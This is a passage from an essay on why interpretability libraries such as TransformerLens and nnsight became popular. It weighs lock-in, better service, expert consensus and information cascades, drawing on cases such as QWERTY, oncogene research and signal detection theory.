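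British coal wagons are a better example for the other side. According to Puffert, railways kept using very small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although the economic historian Peter Scott estimates that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little unless a large share were replaced. That happened only after the government nationalised coal and the railways. Puffert thinks this may be a third-degree case, but that depends on whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules, which Scott did not work out.

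### The evidence on QWERTY

The best-known supposed case of an inferior product winning is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which Paul David introduced to economists in 1985. He argued that typing schools gave QWERTY its lead, as the previous section described, and that it survived because keyboards and typists' skills have to match, a layout becomes more useful as more people learn it, and typists find it hard to unlearn one. The rival in his account is the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1936, which puts the most common letters under the typist's resting fingers.

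David repeated a claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard pays for itself within ten days of the start of training. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They traced the ten-day claim to a 1944 US Navy study. No library they tried could find it, so they got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. They describe the study in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in *Reason* magazine.

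In the study, 14 Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute to about 37.

The comparison was unfair in several ways. The Navy's report doesn't explain how the experimenters chose either group, and only the Dvorak typists are known to have had newly overhauled machines. The experimenters also measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. This averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without it, the gain would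 rise from 28% to roughly 50%, which is much closer to the Dvorak group's gain but still below it.

Dvorak also had a stake in the result. He owned the patent and was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government. His General Services Administration report, *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), compares ten typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with ten, chosen for equal ability, who received identical instruction on the standard QWERTY keyboard. The Dvorak group needed 100 hours to regain their old speed, according to the encyclopaedia-style article *Dvorak keyboard layout*. The QWERTY group began their extra training only after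 that. Strong found no advantage for Dvorak in typing speed or speed of training.

Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters dispute this and say Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong. Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage also vary. Puffert notes that it is 2 to 6% at most in the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

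Puffert accepts that switching to Dvorak would not be worthwhile, but this depends heavily on the estimated speed advantage. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, she recovers the time after roughly 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. At 10% it takes half as long, and if the advantage is zero, as Strong found, she never recovers it. Someone who has not yet learned to type has nothing to unlearn, and would gain even from a 2% advantage if Dvorak keyboards were equally easy to find. So experienced users can be right not to switch even if another option would be better for newcomers.

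David replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had misconstrued the issue and that their notion of third-degree path dependence is incoherent. Puffert explains that people who study path dependence generally care more about whether history shaped an outcome than about whether a market failed. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did.

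The experiments make it unlikely that Dvorak's keyboard was much better than QWERTY, so QWERTY is a poor example of a bad product winning. QWERTY may still have won because of who taught it. Similarly, an interpretability library could be as good as its rivals and owe its popularity to its tutorials.

### Converters and free code

A converter is a device or software layer that lets users of one standard work with another, which makes an early lead less decisive. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn described a famous example in a 1988 article on the history of electricity supply. Early power systems used either direct or alternating current, and the rotary converter connected the two. Owners of direct-current equipment could then draw on an alternating-current network without scrapping it.

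Converters have disadvantages too. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1992 article that an imperfect converter can leave people worse off overall, because it weakens their incentive to agree on one standard. They also found that a dominant firm may have reason to make conversion costly.

Locking users in is harder with free, open code. Anyone can read how TransformerLens names and computes an activation and write a converter without asking permission. A researcher can also install a second library in minutes, try it on the same Hugging Face model, and go back if she doesn't like it. Switching still takes some effort, mostly the time she needs to learn the new library and rewrite her old experiments.

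### How the libraries competed

TransformerLens 2 and nnsight had almost opposite strengths. TransformerLens's common implementation let an experiment written for one model run on another, but adding each new architecture took a lot of work. The library supported roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Jonah Larson, now its main maintainer, admits in the version 3.0 announcement that the library lagged behind the field while requests for new models piled up.

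nnsight wraps the original Hugging Face model, which avoids the small numerical mismatches that a rewritten one can introduce. However, the user has to deal with whatever names the model's developers chose. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, gives the example of a model's list of layers, which is "model.transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.model.layers" in Llama, a family of models from Meta.

The originals can also change. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return an activation directly instead of as the first item in a tuple, a list-like container. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, code that took the first item to get the activations for every prompt in a batch might now get only those for the first prompt.

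Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives the parts of every supported model the same names. The original names still work too. When it loads a model, it also checks that the activations have the expected shapes and that changing them affects the output. These tests caught the problem with version 4.54 on the day it appeared, although Dumas warns that they are only sanity checks and may miss subtler bugs.

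TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026, five months after nnterp, and combines original models with uniform names in much the same way. For each architecture, the TransformerLens developers write an adapter that maps the parts of the Hugging Face model onto a common set of components.

| Library | Code that runs the model | Names of the parts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | Its own | Uniform | About 200 models |
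| nnsight | Hugging Face's | Different for each architecture | Any Hugging Face architecture |
| nnterp | Hugging Face's, through nnsight | Uniform | More than 50 tested variants |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Hugging Face's | Uniform | 48 architectures, about 9,000 models |

The new version of TransformerLens includes aliases that translate old hook names into new ones, so "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" still works although the preferred name is now "blocks.0.hook_in". In the migration guide's example, a typical notebook needs a new import, a new loading call and, if the user wants the old weight processing, one extra line. Compatibility is incomplete, since the new loader dropped some options, including the one for splitting a model across several processors. Larson may also remove the aliases in version 4.0 because they take work to maintain.

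This converter makes it easy to move from an older version of TransformerLens to a newer one, but it doesn't help users move to nnsight.

### Competition or absorption

Liebowitz and Margolis could cite the redesign as support for their view that people who know they would benefit from an improvement will be willing to pay for it. Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, asked for $10,000 to pay himself for two months of work on it through Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, funded the two months. He commented that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve, and that the new design would help several of his own projects, though he would not profit financially. The library had no corporate owner that could expect to earn the money back, so donors filled the role of B's owner in the calculation above.

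The redesign can also be read as an incumbent keeping its users by adopting a rival's best idea, because nnsight had been wrapping original models since 2024. Another commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and the evaluation organisation METR. Many of their owners can now get most of the benefit of nnsight's approach by changing a few lines of code, without switching libraries, and they may never have compared the two.

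The TransformerLens redesign can't have started as a response to nnterp, because Larson writes that the project had been working towards it for more than a year, and so since well before Dumas published nnterp. The developers may have learned from nnsight, but Larson mentions neither library in the announcement and gives the difficulty of adding models as the reason for the change, a problem that would have annoyed users even if TransformerLens had had no rivals.

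Absorbing a rival's idea is a normal part of competition. When Sony's representatives saw the VHS machine in 1976, they thought it was a copy of theirs, and afterwards each side quickly matched the other's improvements. Video buyers benefited, and TransformerLens users benefit from the redesign whether or not nnsight inspired it. But continued use after a redesign is weaker evidence of judgement than switching to a rival, because people who stay while their library improves may not have made a choice. A large user base after the redesign could therefore reflect satisfaction, habit or both.

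Some evidence comes from researchers who compared the libraries. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave 16 European researchers free access to large models on a remote cluster through nnsight, from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use. They often judged nnsight better than TransformerLens, mainly because it let them run experiments remotely and fitted well with PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. The organisers had chosen people who needed a lot of computing power, so the result probably overstates nnsight's appeal to someone studying GPT-2 on a laptop. Still, it suggests that researchers notice how well a library serves them and can prefer a less established one for that reason.

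### Better service and valid methods

None of the main reasons these researchers gave concerned whether a method supports the conclusions people draw from it. The features they used most included activation patching, which TransformerLens also offers, and the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see what the model would predict at that point. nnterp also has a built-in logit lens. A researcher who switches from TransformerLens to nnsight can therefore keep using the same methods, and she may be switching for remote computing rather than because of any judgement about the logit lens.

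Competition improves what users can notice. Someone who bought a Betamax recorder learned on the first evening that a football game would not fit on the tape. A researcher finds out within minutes that a library can't load her model or that its documentation is poor. Differences between a rewritten model and the original are harder to spot, but she can find them by comparing the two models' outputs directly.

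An invalid method can run without producing an error. Direct logit attribution, for example, can attribute a rise in a word's score to a component even though deleting the component would leave the score unchanged. Whichever package the researcher uses, she gets a number she can plot. If she wants to finish experiments quickly, a library that applies the method to 9,000 models serves her better than one that applies it to 200, even if the method is wrong for her question.

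## The case that common use reflects shared judgement

Researchers can expose an invalid method by testing it and publishing the results, whereas competition between libraries does little to expose one. A method that survives several years of testing may well be sound. If TransformerLens mostly offers such methods, its popularity could reflect the judgement of the researchers who tested them, even if most users came for the tutorials.

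Philosophers have long disagreed about whether agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge. The Roman physician Galen thought that philosophers' quarrels showed they had none, whereas John Stuart Mill thought people need dissent to correct their mistakes. The philosopher Boaz Miller mentions both in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), but asks more narrowly when an outsider who can't check a claim can infer that it is true from experts' agreement.

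### Tucker's knowledge hypothesis

*The epistemic significance of consensus* (Tucker, 2003) treats a consensus as an event to be explained. One explanation, which Tucker calls the "knowledge hypothesis", is that people agree because they share knowledge. They may also agree because they are afraid to object or had the same teacher. A consensus is good evidence only if shared knowledge explains it better than the alternatives do.

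Suppose 100 researchers use the same method, and knowledge and shared training at first seem equally likely explanations. If the probability of such agreement is 0.6 under knowledge and 0.5 under shared training (both figures are invented), the agreement raises the probability of knowledge from 50% to only 55% (0.6 / 1.1). If the researchers trained in unrelated places, so that the second figure is 0.05, the probability of knowledge rises to 92% (0.6 / 0.65).

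According to Tucker, knowledge is most likely to be the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members share nothing else that could explain their agreement, such as an employer or an ideology. Soviet biologists' support for Lysenko's theory was coerced, because dissenters risked the Gulag. Nobody forces interpretability researchers to use TransformerLens, and it has many users, but many of them learned from the same tutorials, which could also explain why they use it.

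Miller thinks that even a large and varied group can easily agree for bad reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, the consensus was mistakenly that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure because patients took antacids for years. These separate influences all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory.

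Users of an interpretability library can converge in a similar way. One wants to start quickly, another has to run her supervisor's code, and a third accepts whatever his coding assistant writes. None of these reasons has anything to do with whether direct logit attribution is valid.

Tucker also requires complete agreement, which makes an accidental consensus seem very unlikely. Miller responds with an example of 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing something. The chance that all of them believe it is 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. Since real scientific communities nearly always contain a few dissenters, he counts agreement among at least 90 as a consensus too.

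### Miller's three conditions

Miller keeps the idea that knowledge must be the best explanation of a consensus, but he replaces Tucker's conditions. He wants to rule out luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a broken watch, circumstances that mislead everyone, and agreement for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists hid their disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the expertise.

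Miller's first condition is social calibration, which means that people are agreeing about the same thing. They need to share a formalism, basic assumptions about what exists, and standards of evidence. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality, so he limits their consensus to the theory's empirical content.

A library gives its users something like this common mathematics. Two researchers who run the same patching code will both find that a head has a recovery of, say, 0.80. But they agree on the validity of the method only if they also agree on what that number is evidence for. One might think it shows that the head finds the right name, while the other thinks the head merely passes the name on.

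Apparent consilience requires that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and that the group doesn't ignore contrary evidence. For example, a pattern that appears under different types of microscope is probably in the sample and not an effect of the instrument. A thousand papers that use the same attribution code are more like a thousand photographs taken through one microscope, because a flaw in the code could affect them all.

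Users of a library would therefore need evidence from elsewhere. They could delete model components and see how behaviour changes, test a method on small models built to run a known algorithm, or repeat a finding in other software. They would also have to consider results that count against their methods, such as the gap between direct logit attribution and the direct effect in GPT-2 Small.

The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines that several kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them. The evidence still seems to point one way, but the funding now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. Diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

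For the use of TransformerLens to show shared judgement, the library would need support from people who did not learn the methods from Nanda and have no stake in its success. Nanda's large share of the papers on the project's own list weakens the case, although the public repositories that rely on the library come from a wider range of people. That wider range strengthens the case only if those people have formed their own views of the methods.

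The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that diversity is unnecessary if the rules for assessing evidence are strict enough, and that too much diversity can interfere with those rules, as Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*.

All three conditions are matters of degree. If a consensus falls well short of them, Miller concludes only that people's agreement adds no evidence for the claim, which could still be true. Activation patching, for example, could be an excellent method even if its popularity were no evidence of its quality.

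### Relying on people who have checked

Most users of a library have never tested it, which may seem a good reason to ignore their agreement. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued similarly that a guru's followers add no support to his opinion if they believe whatever he says. For Goldman, someone's agreement counts only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Miller objects that this undervalues cooperation, because large groups often reach better conclusions by dividing the work and relying on one another's results.

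In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Miller defends what he calls the epistemic dependence thesis, which holds that whether a person knows something can depend on evidence that other members of her community have and she doesn't. For some scientific claims, no individual could review all the evidence.

The best argument for taking ordinary users' agreement seriously is that they can reasonably rely on other people's checks. TransformerLens's developers test it and its users report errors, so a doctoral student can trust its folding code without reading it, just as she trusts PyTorch to multiply matrices correctly. If she checked everything herself, she would have little time for experiments.

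Miller endorses the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that scientists should demand stronger evidence when an error would do more harm. A student looking for an interesting attention head can therefore do less checking than a company that uses the same method to argue that its model is safe.

But this argument supports only claims that somebody has checked. The philosopher John Beatty points out that a consensus may show that researchers trust each other's results without showing that anyone has tested the theory rigorously, and Miller adds that the validity of the consensus depends on whether that trust is justified. The developers' tests check only whether the software implements its methods accurately. If the student also assumes that direct logit attribution supports her conclusion, she needs to rely on someone who has examined the method.

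### Published guidance on method validity

Several researchers have publicly examined activation patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the result, and found that these choices can change which parts of a model seem important. They generally preferred replacing words with similar ones, such as "John" with "Mary", to adding random noise, which can put the model into states it would not normally reach. They also favoured measuring the result by the difference between two words' scores.

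Nanda's demonstration notebook already swapped names and used the difference in scores. Anyone who copied it got settings that Nanda later defended with evidence, even if they didn't know why he had chosen them. Miller defends this kind of dependence on experts.

Stefan Heimersheim and Nanda gave more advice in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), including on the direction of the patch. Suppose a model answers correctly only if heads 1 and 2 both work. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run achieves nothing, because the other head is still corrupted. Copying one corrupted activation into the clean run spoils the answer. If either head is enough by itself, the results are reversed:

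| How the heads work | One clean activation in the corrupted run | One corrupted activation in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | No effect | Spoils the answer |
| Either is sufficient | Restores the answer | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can miss an important head. The library runs either one without raising an error, so she has to know what each one tests.

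Nanda co-wrote both guides, so they are weak evidence of social diversity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, has a broader group of authors. They include Nanda, Joseph Bloom of SAELens, and David Bau and Atticus Geiger, who helped develop nnsight and pyvene respectively. People behind competing libraries thus agreed on a list of the field's unsolved problems.

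That agreement is better evidence of shared judgement than the popularity of any of their libraries, because the authors had to say what they thought. But much of what they agreed on is that the field's methods need work, including on how to divide a network into meaningful parts and how to check that a description of a part is correct.

*MIB*, a benchmark published the same year by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on common tasks. One part tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable, and on that part the features found by sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. A benchmark lets researchers prefer a method for its results rather than its popularity, though they can still dispute whether the tasks measure the right thing.

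### Information cascades

Even people who try to find the better option can converge on the worse one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analyse people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. A cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

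Suppose library A is better than library B, but nobody knows this. Each researcher tries both and forms a private impression of which is better, and this impression is right two times in three. Nobody benefits from using the same library as others.

The first researcher follows her impression. If she chooses A and the second researcher's impression also favours A, he chooses A too. If his impression favours B, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. So when she chooses A, he also chooses A with probability 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. If she mistakenly chooses B, he also chooses B with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

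| First two choices | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2/3 · 5/6 = 5/9 | Everyone else chooses A |
| Both B | 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9 | Everyone else chooses B |
| One of each | 2/9 | The next researcher is in the same position as the first |

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance of ending up with the worse library is (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. A researcher choosing alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the field does hardly any better.

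To see why the third researcher joins in, suppose the first two chose A but her own impression favours B. The first researcher's choice shows that his or her impression favoured A, which makes A twice as likely as B to be the better library. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have been a coin toss. Its probability was 5/6 if A is better and 2/3 if B is better, a ratio of 1.25. The third researcher's own impression halves the odds, which leaves 2 · 1.25 / 2 = 1.25 to 1 in favour of A. She should therefore choose A even though her own impression favoured B.

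She would have chosen A in any case, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds as she did, and so does everyone after him. In this example, a cascade has begun by the fourth choice 95% of the time. A library with 1,000 users may then reflect only two people's impressions, and the chance that it is the better one is 71%. If 101 researchers had written down their impressions and voted, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

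If impressions are more accurate, say right nine times in ten, only 6% of cascades end with the worse library. It also helps if an expert goes first. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's impression is right 80% of the time, while everyone else's is right two times in three. They should all follow her, and the field then ends up with the worse library 20% of the time instead of 29%. Newcomers who copied Nanda may have been acting just as sensibly. But in this case the whole field's choice reflects one person's judgement.

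Users of interpretability libraries see more than each other's choices, because they publish notebooks, bug reports and criticism. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if everyone could see all the earlier impressions, enough contrary evidence would change people's behaviour. But their model assumes that everyone has some evidence about which option is better. A user can quickly form an impression of a library's documentation, but may have no evidence about whether its attribution method is valid.

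### How new evidence breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because so little evidence supports it. In the example, a researcher whose own impression favours B still chooses A, but the odds that A is better are only 1.25 to 1. Suppose somebody then publishes a test that favours B, and such tests are right 60% of the time. The test multiplies the odds for A by 0.4 / 0.6, lowering them to 0.83 to 1. She now chooses B, while someone whose impression favours A still chooses A, so people's choices again reveal what they think. This happens whether three people or a million had joined the cascade.

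Regularly publishing evidence makes errors much less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private impressions are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are correct with no public results, and 98% are correct with an average of ten public results per 1,000 people. They also describe a New Mexico village where the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949. The new corn yielded three times as much, but the villagers thought it tasted worse.

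Guides and benchmarks give researchers public evidence about interpretability methods. If a method were popular only because researchers were copying one another, even a fairly weak benchmark could make them reconsider it. A method that stays popular after several good tests therefore has better support than an untested one.

Network effects are harder to overcome than cascades. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, explain that earlier choices in a cascade convey information about a benefit, whereas with a network effect adoption itself provides the benefit. Even if a benchmark convinces a researcher that library B is better, her colleagues may still use A. But she can often change her method without changing her library, for example by using a different measure in a patching experiment. New evidence should therefore affect researchers' choice of methods sooner than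 their choice of software.

### When the evidence runs out too early

Sharing all the evidence doesn't guarantee the right choice either. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, studied how a central authority chooses among technologies of unknown merit. The authority can improve the expected result, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis with a model of the same kind, assumes that each technology improves with use and that the authority uses one at a time. Its simulations suggest that the more technologies improve with use, the earlier the authority settles on one and the more likely it is to choose the inferior one.

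An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose library A gives a correct result in 70% of projects and library B in 60%, and a careful funder tries each on three projects. B will give more correct results than A 24% of the time. The funder may then sensibly continue with B. Its developers use the experience to improve it, while she learns nothing more about A.

Cowan's conclusion doesn't transfer easily to a whole research field, where different groups can test several libraries at once. Cantner and Vannuccini also doubt that lock-in is inescapable when innovation continues. In their model, a market that is converging on one option can change course under certain conditions.

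In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a related problem among scientists who share their results. The scientists choose between a familiar method and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses whichever seems better, then updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If they all see every result, one unlucky run can lead them all to abandon the new method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Scientists who hear from only a few colleagues take longer to agree but are more often right, a finding known as the Zollman effect.

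In Zollman's 2010 model, strong initial views can also protect a community, because some scientists keep testing an option that others have given up. According to Miller's review, trouble comes from combining strong views with fast communication. Zollman applied this explanation to stomach ulcers, and Miller criticised him for leaving out drug companies' interests and differences in scientists' status.

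Other critics have questioned how general the effect is. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that it appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are nearly equally good or each scientist has little data. With easier problems, more communication does little harm. Bennett Holman and Bruner changed a different assumption by adding scientists who stay biased whatever the evidence. Miller reports that a community can then settle on a falsehood or never agree.

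Interpretability researchers share notebooks and results quickly, and it is hard to tell whether a method is valid, so they may be at some risk of settling on a library or method too early. People who keep working with nnsight or pyvene reduce that risk for libraries, but not for methods if they run the same patching experiments.

### Disagreement among users of the same library

Researchers who use the same library often disagree about its methods, which is evidence that choosing a library doesn't mean endorsing them. Nanda, for example, is sceptical of incremental work on sparse autoencoders, while other people who use his library continue to train them. A researcher who wants to show that direct logit attribution is misleading may load GPT-2 into TransformerLens with the same line of code as a colleague who relies on the method.

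TransformerLens offers activation patching, direct logit attribution and simple deletion of components. A researcher may trust one of these methods and never use the others, so even if every researcher chose TransformerLens, that would be weak evidence that they endorse any particular method. The method they use in a published paper is somewhat better evidence, especially if they explain why they preferred it to the alternatives.

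## The case that tools and standards of judgement form together

A fourth explanation is that researchers learn what a good experiment looks like partly from the tools they train on, and later judge methods by what they learned. The other three explanations, lock-in, better service and shared judgement, all assume that researchers have standards of evidence before they choose their software. A student may apply those standards, or ignore them because her supervisor already has the code, but the library doesn't shape them. If the fourth explanation is right, we can't cleanly separate TransformerLens's convenience from researchers' approval of its methods, because the convenience helped to produce the approval.

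### How oncogenes spread through cancer research

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura describes how a theory and a set of techniques spread together. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students and administrators, and observed laboratory work. She returned to the idea of a "standardised package" in 1992.

Before the mid-1970s, researchers studied cancer as a disease of the cell, the immune system or the whole organism, and had no way to test theories about it at the molecular level. Recombinant DNA techniques, which let biologists isolate, copy and transfer genes, made such tests possible. Because of the oncogene theory, researchers looked for normal genes that can turn into cancer genes.

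The techniques spread once they had become routine. Separating pieces of DNA by weight required "golden hands" and a centrifuge until companies sold equipment that made it easy. By 1982, a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes and order enzymes by post. The biologist Walter Gilbert gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced DNA, and within seven months the student had worked out about 1,000 letters of its sequence.

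This made problems "doable", in Fujimura's term. A laboratory could investigate them with the standard techniques, afford what it needed, and expect the results to satisfy funders and colleagues. One researcher described the work as identifying a protein, then cloning and sequencing its gene. The researcher said that there was always money for sequencing, and that it might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information.

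The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The category was new in 1983, so some of the growth may reflect relabelling of existing projects. But the institutes' support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were joining the field mainly because so many others had.

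This case differs from simple lock-in because the package also changed what many researchers thought cancer was. They came to see it as a disease of DNA, so experiments on DNA became the obvious way to study it. Oncogene researchers also gave away probes, which are pieces of DNA used to find particular genes. They had designed these probes around hypotheses about the causes of cancer, so a laboratory that ordered one also received a question to investigate with it.

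Some of the newcomers also had scientific reasons to move. Tumour virologists had found viral genes that caused cancer in laboratory animals, but nobody had attributed naturally occurring tumours to those genes, and critics were attacking the programme that funded the work. Fujimura's study therefore shows that convenience and judgement both played a part, but not how much each contributed. She leaves it as an empirical question whether packages of theory and method matter as much in other fields.

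### How a statistical test became a theory of hearing

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) goes further in *From Tools to Theories*, arguing that scientists can get ideas for new theories from the tools they use to test existing ones. He also argues that their colleagues accept the new theories more readily once they use the same tools. One of his examples is how faint a sound a person can hear.

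From the early nineteenth century, psychologists held that a person hears a tone only if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, called a threshold. In the mid-1950s, W. P. Tanner, John Swets and others proposed that the listener behaves like a statistician using a Neyman-Pearson test, a procedure for choosing between two hypotheses by setting a cut-off that balances two kinds of error.

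Suppose that on each trial the listener's nervous system produces a number x. With background noise alone, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tone raises the mean to d, which measures how well the listener can hear it. The evidence for a tone is the likelihood ratio, which tells us how much more probable x is with a tone than without one:

likelihood ratio = e^(dx − d²/2).

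The listener reports a tone if this ratio exceeds a criterion, which depends on how common tones are and how bad each error would be. If half the trials contain a tone and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 1. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, it is 2. For d = 1, the ratio reaches 1 when x = 0.5, and 2 when x = 0.5 + ln 2 = 1.19. These invented values give the following results:

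| Cost of a false alarm | Cut-off for x | Tones reported | False alarms when there is no tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a miss | 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
| Twice a miss | 1.19 | 42% | 12% |

The listener hears equally well in both cases but is more cautious in the second. An experimenter who believed in fixed thresholds and counted only the reported tones would conclude that the listener's hearing had got worse. She would have to count false alarms as well to see her mistake. As far as Gigerenzer can tell, psychologists did not commonly record both misses and false alarms before they adopted statistical testing.

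The new theory led to a new kind of data and changed how its supporters treated the old kind. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with many existing results, and then criticised the form of those results. Their criticism may well have been right, since their theory separates how well people hear from how cautiously they answer, and the threshold theory doesn't. But someone who trusted the older experiments would have had a reason to reject the new theory.

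Gigerenzer tests his account on two earlier cases. American psychologists adopted statistical inference between about 1940 and 1955. By the end of that period, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals used it. L. L. Thurstone had published a mathematically equivalent model of perception in 1927, but neither he nor his followers thought of the perceiver as weighing the consequences of errors. Egon Brunswik compared the perceiver to a statistician in the 1940s, but most of his colleagues rejected the idea.

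Both cases fit the claim, and either could have contradicted it, but Gigerenzer knows of only one case of each kind. Brunswik also modelled perception on correlation, which a rival group of psychologists favoured. His colleagues may therefore have objected to his choice of statistics more than to the analogy.

In *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (2011), the Spanish version of an earlier chapter, Gigerenzer and Thomas Sturm warn that researchers can reason in a circle, favouring theories that match their tools and then supporting those theories with data that only the same tools can produce. But they point out that many tools never inspired a theory of the mind, including the weights in early experiments on perception and, more recently, brain scanners. So even a very common tool may not influence a field's theories.

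### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) presents an early version of a similar idea for machine learning. A research idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed decades before researchers widely accepted the approach, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications it requires. Graphics chips, developed for games and films, were good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

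Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical reasoning but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded with different hardware. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so poor tools delayed the field's favourable judgement of them but didn't prevent it.

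*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) applies the argument to how researchers compare models. A fashionable model attracts more follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results, and people then take those results as evidence that it was better all along.

### Units and cheap measurements in interpretability

An interpretability library has to divide a model into parts before anyone can patch or delete one. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each layer, and their combined output at each token position is a list of 768 numbers. TransformerLens reshapes this list into 12 rows of 64, one for each head. The numbers stay the same, but a user can now overwrite a single head's output with one line of code. A pattern spread thinly across all 12 heads has no row, so the user would have to find and define it.

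Newer software divides models in much the same way. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a package that combines several existing libraries. In this package, the address "L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1" refers to the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. The query is the vector a head uses to select the tokens it reads from.

However, the idea that heads are meaningful units is older than Nanda's library, TransformerLens. Transformers compute each head's attention separately, and in 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues described heads as components that read from and write to the residual stream. Elhage also helped build Garcon, the source of TransformerLens's core features. The theory and the software therefore partly share an origin, as the oncogene theory and its probes did. TransformerLens made an existing theory easy to apply, and newcomers could learn the theory and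 the library from the same notebook.

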